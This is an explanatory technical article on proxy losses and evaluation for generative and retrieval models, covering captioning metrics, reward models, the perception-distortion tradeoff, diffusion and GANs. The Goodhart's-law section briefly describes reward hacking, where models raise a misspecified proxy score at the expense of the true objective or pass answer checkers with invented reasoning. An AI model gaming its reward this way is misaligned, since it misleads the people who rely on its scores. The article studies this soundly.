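# Specifying error for generation and retrieval tasks

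## What a loss function needs, and what generation and retrieval lack

A loss function is a formula that turns a model's output into a number, and training adjusts the model to lower that number. This works well when someone can write down the correct answer, such as the animal in a photograph or the sale price of a house. It works less well for systems that generate images and text, or that search a collection for passages relevant to a question (retrieval), because nobody has a formula for a good picture, a good summary or a useful search result. Developers therefore train these systems on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about.

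### From output to gradient

A model's behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters, which the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* compares to knobs in its chapter *Introduction*. In each training step, the model produces an output from an input, and the loss function compares that output with a recorded answer and returns a number, with lower numbers being better by convention. An algorithm called gradient descent then calculates the gradient, the set of rates at which the loss changes with each parameter, and moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. A usable loss must therefore give a number for any output, and that number must respond to small changes in the parameters.

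Suppose a classifier looks at a photograph of a cat and assigns probability 0.8 to "cat" and 0.2 to "dog". The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which for a single example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the right class:

$$-\ln(0.8) \approx 0.22$$

The loss would be 0.69 at probability 0.5, 2.30 at 0.1, and zero at 1. The classifier computes its probabilities from a raw score for each class, and the slope of the loss with respect to the "cat" score is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so raising that score by 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.02. Gradient descent traces this slope back through the network to every parameter that contributed to the score.

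Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge explain why counting mistakes fails as a training signal, though it seems the more natural measure. The classifier predicts whichever class has the highest score, so the count stays the same as the probability of "cat" rises from 0.8 to 0.82, and changes only when another class takes the lead. Everywhere else the slope is zero, which gives gradient descent no direction in which to adjust the model. Cross-entropy is thus already a substitute for the number of mistakes, but a close one, because a loss below 0.69 on an example means that the right class has more than half the probability and the prediction is correct.

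### Two captions of one photograph

Generation has no such guarantee. *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016), a paper on scoring image captions, gives two captions of the same image from COCO, a public collection of captioned photographs: "A shiny metal pot filled with some diced veggies" and "The pan on the stove has chopped vegetables in it". They mean almost the same thing but have no words in common.

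If the training set holds only the caption about the pot and a model produces the one about the pan, a loss based on shared words treats the output as a complete failure. Cross-entropy also penalizes the model for giving probability to the pan caption, even though that caption is good. If the model gives each caption probability 0.5, its loss on the recorded one is 0.69, and the loss falls to zero as the model shifts all its probability onto the pot caption.

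Word overlap can just as easily score a pair of captions too high. Anderson and colleagues also compare "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" with "A giraffe standing on top of a green field". The captions describe very different pictures, yet six of the nine words in the giraffe caption also appear in the other, five of them in a row. A measure of word overlap therefore scores this pair far above the pot and the pan.

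### Four separate difficulties

In the caption example, many outputs are acceptable but only a few of them are recorded. People often confuse this problem with others that have different remedies, so it helps to separate them.

Datasets often record few acceptable outputs because collecting them takes work. For *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015), Chen, Fang and colleagues collected five captions for each photograph, and forty for a random 5,000 of the test photographs. They then collected one more human caption per test image and scored it as if a machine had written it. On BLEU-4, which is based on matching runs of one to four words, the human captions scored 0.217 against five references and 0.471 against forty. Most of the difference presumably comes from having more references to match.

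The same shortage affects the fine-tuning of language models, the stage at which developers train an existing model further on chosen examples. Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, observe that this stage typically pairs each prompt with a single response. For $N$ prompts with $K$ responses each, they split the variance of the measured loss into two parts:

$$\frac{V_{\text{prompts}}}{N} + \frac{V_{\text{responses}}}{NK}$$

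Extra responses shrink only the right-hand part. They help most when good responses to the same prompt vary widely, but they cannot replace new prompts. Retrieval has a similar shortage, since dozens of passages in a collection may answer a question when annotators have marked only one.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sorted real chatbot queries by whether they allow one valid answer or several, and counted 26,070 open-ended queries and 8,817 closed ones. The proportion is only a rough guide, since a language model did the sorting and the sample covered short English queries, but open-ended requests are clearly common.

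Quality can also depend on the whole output, or on a person's need, rather than on parts that a formula can score separately. Every sentence of a story may be sound while the ending contradicts the beginning. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) describes this mismatch in language models, where the standard loss scores one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and almost all evaluations score the entire output. In retrieval, the score often leaves out the person asking. The textbook chapter notes that PageRank, the early Google method, scored web pages without regard to the query and relied on a separate filter to find relevant candidates. Authority may be a property of a page, but its usefulness depends on who is asking, since a vet and a worried dog owner can type the same question and need different passages.

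People can usually judge whole outputs, but they disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators compared the same pairs of chatbot responses. Annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, excluding pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. Over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt, so carelessness explains little of the divergence. When the prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift, some annotators preferred a 356-word answer and others a 53-word one. Averaging their votes can produce a score that matches nobody's view.

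Human judging is also expensive. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) notes how hard it is to hire raters with the expertise to assess long texts. Training also needs a score at every step, far more often than any panel of people could supply one.

The remaining difficulty is purely technical. Some measures are easy to compute but give no usable gradient. Examples are the error count, whether a program passes its tests, and whether a relevant passage appears among the top ten search results, which changes only when passages swap places. Even when such a measure is exactly what developers want, they still need a smooth substitute or a training method that works without a gradient.

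### Tools for building substitutes

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same possible outputs,

$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

If $P$ gives two captions probability 0.5 each and $Q$ gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the KL divergence from $P$ to $Q$ is 0.51. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives 0.37, so the order matters. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical, and it is infinite when $Q$ gives zero probability to something that has positive probability under $P$. Averaged over the data, cross-entropy equals the KL divergence from the data's distribution to the model's plus a constant that does not depend on the model, so lowering one lowers the other.

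An embedding is a list of numbers that a network uses to represent an image or a text, so that similar items lie close together. The pot caption and the pan caption share no words, but a good embedding would place them near each other. Directions can also carry meaning. In the textbook chapter's example, "Rome" minus "Italy" plus "France" gives "Paris". A search system can embed a query and every passage, then return the passages nearest the query. This replaces the problem of defining relevance with that of training an embedding in which nearness means relevance.

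Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and score. The model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy, is a distribution over outputs. It produces an output, and some scoring procedure returns a number, the reward. With a language model the policy usually writes a full response before any reward arrives, so the score can apply to the whole. Training then raises the probability of outputs that earned high rewards relative to the rest. In its simplest form the method rests on an identity:

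$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}\left[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

Here $y$ is an output, $r(y)$ its reward, $\pi_\theta(y)$ the probability that the policy gives it, and $\theta$ the parameters. The gradient on the right passes through the policy's probabilities, not the reward, so a failed test or a human verdict can serve as a training signal, although training needs many samples to identify which outputs score well. Reinforcement learning removes the gradient difficulty but not the other three, because someone still has to decide what the reward measures.

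### Training losses, evaluation metrics and checkable tasks

An evaluation metric measures how well a trained model performs, normally on data held back from training. It needs no gradient, and it can take more time and resources to compute than a loss because developers compute it far less often. Developers commonly train language models on cross-entropy and then evaluate them with quite different metrics. Reinforcement learning weakens this separation, since any metric that returns a number can become a reward. Gehrmann argues that metrics and reward models (models trained to score outputs) serve much the same purpose and that the two research communities should share methods, but advises against replacing one with the other.

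Choosing a reward is simplest where a program can check the answer, as when a mathematics problem has a known solution or code comes with tests. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) contrasts these tasks with open-ended ones, where a response can succeed in some respects and fail in others, and no single criterion determines its quality. The technical report for the language model *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes one set of rewards for verifiable tasks, with rule-based checkers for logic and code, and another for the rest, where a model compares each response with a fixed reference response.

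Training on verifiable tasks does not appear to be enough for open-ended ones. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares rewards from a verifier with rewards from a reward model on the same prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, a length-adjusted test of chat responses, a model trained on general web questions scored 35.1 with the verifier and 47.8 with the reward model. A model trained with the verifier on 46 times as many web questions scored only 30.3. Gains on verifiable tasks depended little on the type of reward. Because a language model grades AlpacaEval 2, the reward model's advantage may come partly from scoring responses in a similar way to the grader.

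Checkable tasks can also involve proxies. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that a checker for final answers gives the same score to a valid derivation and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. The checker measures the answer accurately, but its designers may also care about the reasoning.

### Goodhart's law and alignment

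Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Response length is an example. Thorough answers tend to be longer than careless ones, so length is some evidence of quality among ordinary answers. But a model trained to maximise length will soon pad its answers, and the correlation that justified the measure will disappear.

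Wang and colleagues distinguish the true objective, $r^*$, which nobody observes directly, from the proxy reward used in training, $\tilde{r}$. The proxy is misspecified whenever it ranks outputs differently from the true objective. A few wrong rankings may do little harm at first, but strong optimisation moves the model towards unusual outputs on which the proxy has had little or no testing, and any errors there start to dominate the score.

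The damage predicted by Goodhart's law varies from case to case. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) analyses how the outcome depends on the extremes of the true goal and of the error in the proxy. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, the highest proxy scores still mostly indicate real quality, and optimisation stays useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further optimisation first stops helping and can then make results worse. This is a theoretical result about particular families of distributions, and developers rarely know before training which case applies.

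The choice of proxy therefore matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Training optimises the proxy, so the designers' intentions affect the model only as far as the proxy expresses them. A more capable optimiser gets better at raising the proxy score, whether or not the intended quality also rises. In their survey, Wang and colleagues use the term reward hacking for gains in proxy score that come at the expense of the true objective.

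Generation does have standard losses. Squared error and next-token cross-entropy are simple and differentiable, and they train the largest models in use. Next-token cross-entropy measures how much probability a model assigns to text that people wrote, including any mistakes in it. Squared error measures distance from a recorded value. According to the textbook chapter, this corresponds to assuming Gaussian noise, meaning one true value with random error around it. A house price fits that assumption fairly well. But when two different images would both be right, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is their average, which is usually blurry even if both images are sharp.

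## Reconstruction error for images

Image restoration shows what squared error rewards, because every task comes with a reference. Developers take a clean photograph, degrade it by adding noise, blurring it or shrinking it, and train a network to recover the original. The standard loss is mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the $n$ pixel values of the original, $x$, and those of the reconstruction, $\hat{x}$:

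$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2$$

Many papers convert the mean squared error (MSE) to decibels as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is $-10\log_{10}\text{MSE}$ for pixel values between 0 and 1. Doubling the MSE lowers the PSNR by about 3 decibels.

### Why squared error produces blur

A degraded image $y$ rarely determines its original. Fine hair and a smooth patch of skin can look the same in a small enough copy, so the network faces a range of plausible originals with different probabilities. For a single pixel, the expected squared error of a guess $a$ splits into two parts:

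$$\mathbb{E}[(x-a)^2 \mid y] = \text{Var}(x \mid y) + (\mathbb{E}[x \mid y]-a)^2$$

The variance is the uncertainty that remains once $y$ is known, and no guess can reduce it. The other part is zero only when the guess equals the average of the plausible originals, weighted by their probabilities. If the edge of a white door against a black wall is equally likely to be in either of two positions five pixels apart, painting the five pixels in between grey gives the lowest expected error. The same averaging blurs every uncertain edge and texture.

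Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, illustrate the problem with a single number in place of an image. Let $x$ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let $y$ be $x$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. If $y = 0.6$, the probability of each value of $x$ is proportional to $e^{-(0.6-x)^2/2}$, which gives 0.137 for −1, 0.410 for 0 and 0.453 for 1. The weighted average is about 0.32, a value that $x$ never takes. Its expected squared error is 0.49, compared with 0.59 for guessing 0 and 0.96 for guessing 1. Training on squared error therefore favours 0.32 over 1, even though 1 has a 45% chance of being exactly right.

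### Why the most probable value also fails

Outputting the most probable value always gives a value that $x$ can take, such as 1 at $y = 0.6$, but over many observations it gives those values in the wrong proportions. With three equally likely values, this rule outputs 0 when $y$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, which happens 29% of the time, although $x$ is 0 in 33% of cases.

The gap grows when one value is less common than its neighbours. If 0 has probability 0.2 and the other two values have 0.4 each, the most probable value is 1 for every positive $y$ and −1 for every negative $y$, so the rule never outputs 0. According to Blau and Michaeli, this happens whenever $\ln(p_1/p_0)$ exceeds 1/2, where $p_1$ is the probability of each outer value and $p_0$ that of the middle one.

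They also tested both rules on a set of images in which one in eleven was blank and the rest were handwritten digits. After adding noise, they restored each image with the average and with the most probable original. The averages were blurry. The most probable originals were sharp, but blanks increasingly dominated as the noise rose, because every blank is the same picture while each digit image is one of 54,000.

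### Distortion and perceptual quality

The two rules fail differently, and squared error alone cannot describe both failures. Blau and Michaeli therefore separate two properties. Distortion is the dissimilarity between a reconstruction and its original, averaged over many images. Perceptual quality is how much reconstructions look like real images, regardless of their similarity to the originals. They define it formally as a distance between the distribution of real images, $p_X$, and the distribution of reconstructions, $p_{\hat{X}}$, so lower is better and zero is perfect.

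This definition matches a common experiment in which people see an image and decide whether it is real or the output of an algorithm. If both kinds are equally frequent, the best possible observer succeeds with probability

$$p_{\text{success}} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,d_{TV}(p_X, p_{\hat{X}})$$

The total variation distance $d_{TV}$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the example where the most probable value is never 0, the real probabilities of −1, 0 and 1 are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the output probabilities are 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The distance is 0.2, so the best observer succeeds 60% of the time. The same observer always succeeds against the squared-error rule, because that rule's outputs almost never land exactly on any of the three values.

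The formula describes an ideal observer, who would catch many statistical differences that people miss. Blau and Michaeli acknowledge that researchers don't yet know which distance best matches human perception, although their results hold for nearly all of the usual ones. Perceptual quality also does not measure accuracy, so a system that ignored its input and returned a random real photograph would get a perfect score.

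### Why no distortion measure is enough

Minimising a well-chosen distortion measure can produce realistic outputs in one setting but not in another. If $x$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, choosing the most probable value outputs each half the time, which matches the distribution of $x$. But if 1 has probability 0.6, the same rule outputs 1 about 62% of the time.

Theorem 1 of Blau and Michaeli shows this fragility more generally. It applies when the degraded image leaves the original uncertain and only one estimator (a rule for turning degraded images into reconstructions) achieves the lowest average distortion. Even if that estimator's outputs match the distribution of the original images, some arbitrarily small change to the data distribution will make the two distributions differ.

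The proof considers changes in how often each degraded image $y$ occurs. The output with the lowest expected distortion for a given $y$ depends on the plausible originals behind it, not on how common $y$ is. If night scenes become more frequent in the data, for example, the best estimator stays the same, but the distributions of real images and outputs both shift. These distributions can remain equal under every such shift only if the estimator draws each output at random from the plausible originals, with the correct probabilities. This would minimise distortion only if all those originals were equally good outputs. Always returning the same one for a given $y$ would then do just as well, which contradicts the assumption that only one estimator is best.

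Theorem 2 covers the remaining case, in which several estimators tie for the lowest distortion. At least one of them has the wrong output distribution, and a loss that measures only distortion doesn't penalize it more than the others.

The perception-distortion function describes the best that any estimator can do:

$$P(D) = \min_{p_{\hat{X}|Y}} d(p_X, p_{\hat{X}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat{X})] \le D$$

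Here $\Delta$ is the distortion measure, $d$ is the distance between distributions, and $p_{\hat{X}|Y}$ is the estimator, which gives a distribution over outputs for each degraded image. $P(D)$ is the smallest distance from the distribution of real images among estimators whose average distortion is at most $D$. It never increases with $D$, because every estimator that meets a stricter limit also meets a looser one. For most common distances the curve is also convex, so the tradeoff is most severe at the extremes. When distortion is near its minimum, reducing it slightly more requires a large loss of realism, and when realism is nearly perfect, improving it slightly more requires a large increase in distortion.

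A system that is not yet on the curve can reduce distortion and improve perceptual quality at the same time. Early methods had room to do both, which explains why distortion seemed a good guide to visual quality for so long. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 algorithms that enlarge images fourfold, and found that lower distortion came with worse perceptual quality only among the algorithms closest to the curve.

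### What SSIM and deep features improve

Squared error treats all pixel differences alike, and several other measures are designed to weight them in a way that is closer to human perception. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of two images by their average brightness, their contrast and the pattern of their pixels. Brightening a whole photograph slightly can produce a large squared error but barely changes SSIM, whereas blurring lowers the contrast and pattern terms.

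Deep-feature distances compare the two images by the activations they produce inside a network trained to recognise objects, instead of by their pixels. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), a widely used version, weights these activations to fit human judgements about which of two altered patches looks closer to an original.

These measures soften the tradeoff because they treat more of the plausible originals as nearly equivalent. Two photographs of grass with the blades in different places differ at almost every pixel but have similar deep features. A sharp patch with misplaced blades can therefore score better than a green smear, and minimising the distance does less damage through averaging.

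The tradeoff remains because the score still compares each output with one original. If a low-resolution face might or might not have glasses, and the features encode whether glasses are present, the lowest-distortion output is either a compromise or whichever version is the safer guess. Always choosing the safer version would remove glasses from too many faces. Deep features can also map several different images to the same activations, which creates the ties that Theorem 2 covers.

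In the comparison of 16 algorithms, Blau and Michaeli measured distortion in six ways, including SSIM and a deep-feature distance, and estimated perceptual quality with a formula that does not use the original image. By all six measures, no algorithm combined very low distortion with very high perceptual quality. *Rethinking Lossy Compression* (Blau and Michaeli, 2019) reports the same pattern for heavily compressed handwritten digits. Minimising a deep-feature distance did not produce realistic digits, and enforcing realism increased that distance.

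Researchers do not classify LPIPS consistently. *Image Restoration via Diffusion Models with Dynamic Resolution* (2026) reports PSNR and SSIM as measures of distortion and LPIPS as a measure of perceptual quality. But under Blau and Michaeli's definitions, LPIPS measures distortion because it needs the original image. A good LPIPS score indicates that an output resembles the original in ways people tend to notice, but it does not show that the outputs as a group follow the distribution of real images.

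### The price of perfect perceptual quality

Blau and Michaeli proved that an algorithm can achieve perfect perceptual quality with at most double the lowest achievable squared error. Their proof uses posterior sampling, which draws one plausible original at random, with the correct probabilities, instead of averaging them. For $y = 0.6$ it returns −1 in 14% of cases, 0 in 41% and 1 in 45%. The true value and the draw vary independently around the same average, so their variances add and the expected squared error is 2 × 0.49 = 0.98. Doubling the error lowers PSNR by 3 decibels, and the most realistic algorithms in their comparison lost nearly that much.

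Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, derived the whole curve for squared error. They measured perceptual quality by the Wasserstein-2 distance, which pairs up the members of two distributions so that the average squared distance within pairs is as small as possible, and then takes the square root. The lowest achievable error is

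$$D(P) = D^* + \left[\max(P^* - P,\, 0)\right]^2$$

where the symbols mean:

- $P$: the largest permitted Wasserstein distance between outputs and real images
- $D(P)$: the lowest mean squared error that any estimator can achieve within that limit
- $D^*$: the error of the averaging estimator, which is the lowest possible
- $P^*$: the Wasserstein distance between the averaging estimator's outputs and real images

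Perfect perceptual quality means $P = 0$, so it adds $(P^*)^2$ to $D^*$. This added error is at most $D^*$ and often less, which agrees with the earlier limit of double the error.

For example, suppose $x$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and $y$ is $x$ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. The averaging estimator outputs $0.5y$, which has a variance of 0.5, half that of $x$. This corresponds to an image with too little contrast. Multiplying $y$ by 0.707 instead restores the variance to 1.

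| Estimator | Mean squared error | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Average, $0.5y$ | 0.500 | 0.293 |
| Halfway, $0.604y$ | 0.521 | 0.146 |
| Perfect quality at lowest error, $0.707y$ | 0.586 | 0 |
| Posterior sampling | 1.000 | 0 |

Perfect perceptual quality raises the error by 17% here, while posterior sampling doubles it. Because the formula is quadratic, closing half of the perceptual gap adds only a quarter of the error that closing all of it would add. Freirich and colleagues conclude that posterior sampling is often wasteful. It is optimal when some components of the image are fully recoverable and the rest are entirely lost, which they consider unlikely in practice.

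They also proved that a weighted average of the averaging estimator's output and the output of the best estimator with perfect quality reaches every point between the two ends. To test this on photographs, they blended the outputs of a network with low squared error and a network with realistic outputs. One blend had almost the same root-mean-square error as a third, established network (18.15 against 18.09) and better estimated perceptual quality. They estimated quality by comparing only the means and covariances of small patches, which gives a lower bound on the true Wasserstein distance.

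A small rise in squared error can still matter. Blau and Michaeli point to medical imaging as a field where accuracy may take priority. A sharp reconstruction might show a plausible blood vessel that the patient does not have, whereas a blurred one would leave the area visibly uncertain.

### Why diffusion models train on squared error and give sharp images

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps, train on squared error and yet produce sharp pictures. Each training step works as follows:

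1. Take a clean image $x_0$ from the training data and choose a noise level $t$ at random.
2. Mix the image with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ to get $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level rises.
3. Give the network $x_t$ and $t$, and train its prediction of the noise, $\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$, to lower the squared error $\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$.

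*Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) explains that predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clean image, because given the noisy image $x_t$, either one determines the other. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average of all the clean images that could have produced $x_t$. At the highest noise level, this average includes nearly the whole training set, so the prediction is very blurry. A model that used this prediction as its final output would be as blurry as any other model that minimises squared error.

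Sampling instead starts from pure noise and repeats a small step many times. An exact step back to a slightly less noisy image would require the clean image, which does not exist yet, so the sampler uses the network's estimate of it, as *Deblurring via Stochastic Refinement* (2021) describes. *Generalization Dynamics of Linear Diffusion Models* (2025) interprets each step as predicting the clean image and then adding back slightly less noise than before. Part of that noise is freshly drawn at every step except the last. The blurry estimate therefore only guides the next small step, after which the network makes a new estimate.

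When each denoising step is small, the model only needs to predict an average. Many very different clean images may be consistent with the current noisy image, but its slightly less noisy versions approximately follow a single Gaussian, which a mean and a variance fully describe. The designers can fix the variance in advance, and minimising squared error finds the mean. *Diffusion Models to Enhance the Resolution of Microscopy Images* (2024) makes the same point with KL divergence. For two Gaussians with the same variance $\sigma^2$, the divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by $2\sigma^2$, so minimising squared error at each step also fits that step's distribution.

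The three-value example shows how repeated averages can lead to one definite value. With noise of variance 1, a position of 0.6 gives an average of 0.32. The sampler moves slightly towards that average and adds a little fresh noise, which can shift the position up or down. Later, when the remaining noise has variance 0.05, a position of 0.6 would give an average of 0.88. At variance 0.01 the average would exceed 0.999, because only one value is still plausible. With exact averages and very many steps, repeated runs from 0.6 at the original noise level would end at −1, 0 and 1 in about 14%, 41% and 45% of cases, so the sampler draws from the posterior using only squared-error predictions.

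Sampling does not require fresh noise at each step. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes sampling as solving a differential equation that continuously transforms noise into data. All the randomness then comes from the starting noise, and different starting noise leads to different images.

Designers must also choose how to weight the noise levels. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) dropped the weights that a bound on the likelihood would require. This reduced the influence of images with very little noise, so training concentrated on harder cases. According to *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021), the change gave much better samples than training on the bound itself.

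This loss uses the noise added during training as its reference, but there is no reference for a generated image. Training moves the model's outputs towards the distribution of the training images, regardless of their quality, so a model trained on badly composed photographs should produce badly composed photographs.

### Reconstruction inside image generators

Many image generators still use ordinary reconstruction error because they run diffusion on compressed images rather than on pixels. First, a pair of networks called an autoencoder learns to compress images. The encoder turns an image into a smaller grid of numbers called a latent, and the decoder turns the latent back into an image. The diffusion model then learns to generate latents, which the decoder turns into images. In the original Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid with four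 numbers at each position, which has 48 times fewer values than the image.

The autoencoder has an exact reference for every output, the input image. But a small latent cannot hold every detail, so decoding is ambiguous in the same way as image restoration. Developers therefore usually combine a pixel error with a deep-feature distance such as LPIPS and a loss from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real images from outputs.

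The more an image is compressed, the more detail the decoder must invent. Blau and Michaeli showed that making the output realistic reduces accuracy only slightly when the code is large, but much more when it is small. In *On Perceptual Lossy Compression*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2021) calculated that, for a decoder that receives only the compressed code, perfect perceptual quality exactly doubles the lowest squared error achievable at a fixed code size. An encoder trained on squared error alone remains optimal, so only the decoder needs to change. They therefore trained an encoder and decoder on squared error, kept the encoder, and trained a second decoder against a discriminator. Their experiments used handwritten digits, so the result is suggestive rather than direct evidence about the autoencoders in image generators.

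Reconstruction error also limits the quality of generated images. If an autoencoder garbles small lettering when reconstructing real photographs, a diffusion model that uses it will still produce garbled lettering, even if the model's latents are flawless. Lower reconstruction error raises this limit but does not ensure that the latents are easy for a diffusion model to learn.

### Choosing the balance at test time

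A doctor and a family restoring an old photograph may want different points on the tradeoff, and training a separate network for each would take a lot of computation. *Training-Free Rate-Distortion-Perception Traversal With Diffusion* (2026) mentions an existing alternative, which is to average several posterior samples. With $K$ independent samples, the expected squared error is $D^*(1 + 1/K)$, where $D^*$ is the minimum. The error falls from $2D^*$ with one sample to $1.25D^*$ with four, but the result becomes blurrier and each additional sample takes another full run of the model.

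Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2026), in *Flow Map Denoisers*, obtain a similar control from one network with no extra computation per step. They build on flow matching, a relative of diffusion that trains a network on squared error to predict a velocity, the direction in which a noisy image should move to become clean. Time runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean image. A flow map instead predicts the average velocity between two times, $s$ and $t$, from which they define a denoiser:

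$$D_{s,t}(x) = x + (1-s)\,v(x,s,t)$$

Here $x$ is an image at time $s$ and $v$ is the average velocity. If $t = s$, the denoiser extends the current direction in a straight line, which produces the blurry average of the plausible originals. If $t = 1$, it uses the average direction of the entire path and reaches the path's endpoint, a realistic image. Values of $t$ in between give intermediate results, and the user can change $t$ without retraining. The authors prove that, for Gaussian data with equal variance in every direction, this procedure exactly follows the optimal curve of Freirich and colleagues.

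The evidence for photographs is experimental. The table gives results for human faces (CelebA) and animal faces (AFHQ), in one task with 90% of the pixels missing and another with motion blur. FID measures the distance between the outputs as a group and real images, so lower is better.

| Task | PSNR, $t=s$ | PSNR, $t=1$ | FID, $t=s$ | FID, $t=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human faces, missing pixels | 27.29 | 26.03 | 48.88 | 46.79 |
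| Human faces, motion blur | 29.79 | 29.42 | 53.65 | 52.61 |
| Animal faces, missing pixels | 24.99 | 23.23 | 13.49 | 9.11 |
| Animal faces, motion blur | 25.40 | 23.31 | 20.37 | 14.04 |

The setting moves both scores in the expected direction in every row, but by very different amounts. For blurred animal faces, FID falls by almost a third and PSNR falls by 2.1 decibels, which means about 60% more squared error. For blurred human faces, neither score changes much. The averages cover 100 samples, which is few for comparing distributions.

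Zilberstein and colleagues also report that when a large square is missing from the image, results near $t = 1$ no longer follow a steady tradeoff. On some other tasks, including enlarging small images, competing methods give more realistic results. Training took about ten days on eight graphics processors, compared with four for an ordinary flow-matching model. Zilberstein and colleagues tested images only up to 256 by 256 pixels and left models that work on latents to future research.

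## Comparing distributions of images: discriminators and Fréchet distance

Image restoration aims to recover an original, but no original exists for a requested picture of a dog on a beach. Developers can still check whether a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. This measures perceptual quality rather than distortion, which is the difference between an output and its reference. High perceptual quality can conflict with low distortion.

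When images are judged as a set, a thousand copies of one flawless portrait would score poorly because real photographs vary, but copies of the training images would score almost perfectly. Borji (2018), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, therefore wanted a good measure to penalise both missing variety and memorised images, and to agree with human judgement. He reviewed more than two dozen measures and found no consensus on which was best.

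Nobody can write down the probability of a photograph, so we have to estimate any distance between the two distributions from samples. One option is to train a second network to find differences between the two sets of samples.

### Adversarial training

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs) in 2014. A GAN has a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a discriminator, which takes an image and outputs the probability that it is real. Training alternates between them:

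1. The generator produces a batch of images.
2. The discriminator receives these images along with a batch of real ones, and gradient descent adjusts it to give the real images higher probabilities and the generated ones lower probabilities.
3. With the discriminator fixed, the generator produces another batch. The gradient runs back through the discriminator to the pixels of each image, and from there to the generator's parameters, which change so that the discriminator's probabilities rise.

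The discriminator thus serves as a learned loss function. If $p$ is the distribution of real images and $q$ that of generated ones, the original objective is

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\ln D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\ln(1-D(x))]$$

For a fixed generator, as Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recall in *AdvFD*, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

$D^*$ assigns 0.75 to an image that is three times as likely under the real distribution as under the generator's. Putting $D^*$ into the objective gives $-\ln 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence from $p$ and from $q$ to an equal mixture of the two. This divergence is zero only when the distributions match, so with a perfect discriminator the generator would minimise a true measure of the difference between them.

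GANs became known for unstable training. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is at its maximum, $\ln 2$, whenever the distributions do not overlap, however close they are. If every real value is 0 and the generator outputs 5, moving its output to 1 leaves the divergence unchanged, so a near-perfect discriminator can give the generator very little guidance. A weak discriminator also guides the generator poorly, because it rewards flaws it has not yet learned to detect. Developers had to keep the two networks in balance even though training either one changed the other's task.

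In 2017, Wasserstein GANs replaced the divergence with a distance that would fall from 5 to 1 in this example. Their discriminator, called a critic, gives each image a score instead of a probability, and the scores of two images may not differ by more than the distance between the images.

GANs also tended to leave out whole kinds of image, a failure called mode dropping or, in severe cases, mode collapse. Suppose half the real images show cats and half show dogs, but the generator produces only perfect cats. The divergence is 0.22, so the objective penalises the omission. But the gradient reaches the generator only through images it has produced, and none of them are dogs. The best discriminator gives each cat a 1/3 probability of being real, and the generator may respond by switching entirely to dogs. Borji points out that asking people to spot the fakes has a similar weakness, because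 a model can pass by doing well on a narrow part of the data.

### The Fréchet distance

Another option avoids the second network's training by comparing summary statistics. A fixed, pretrained network turns every image into an embedding, and the Fréchet distance compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the real embeddings ($r$) with those of the generated ones ($g$):

$$\text{FD} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

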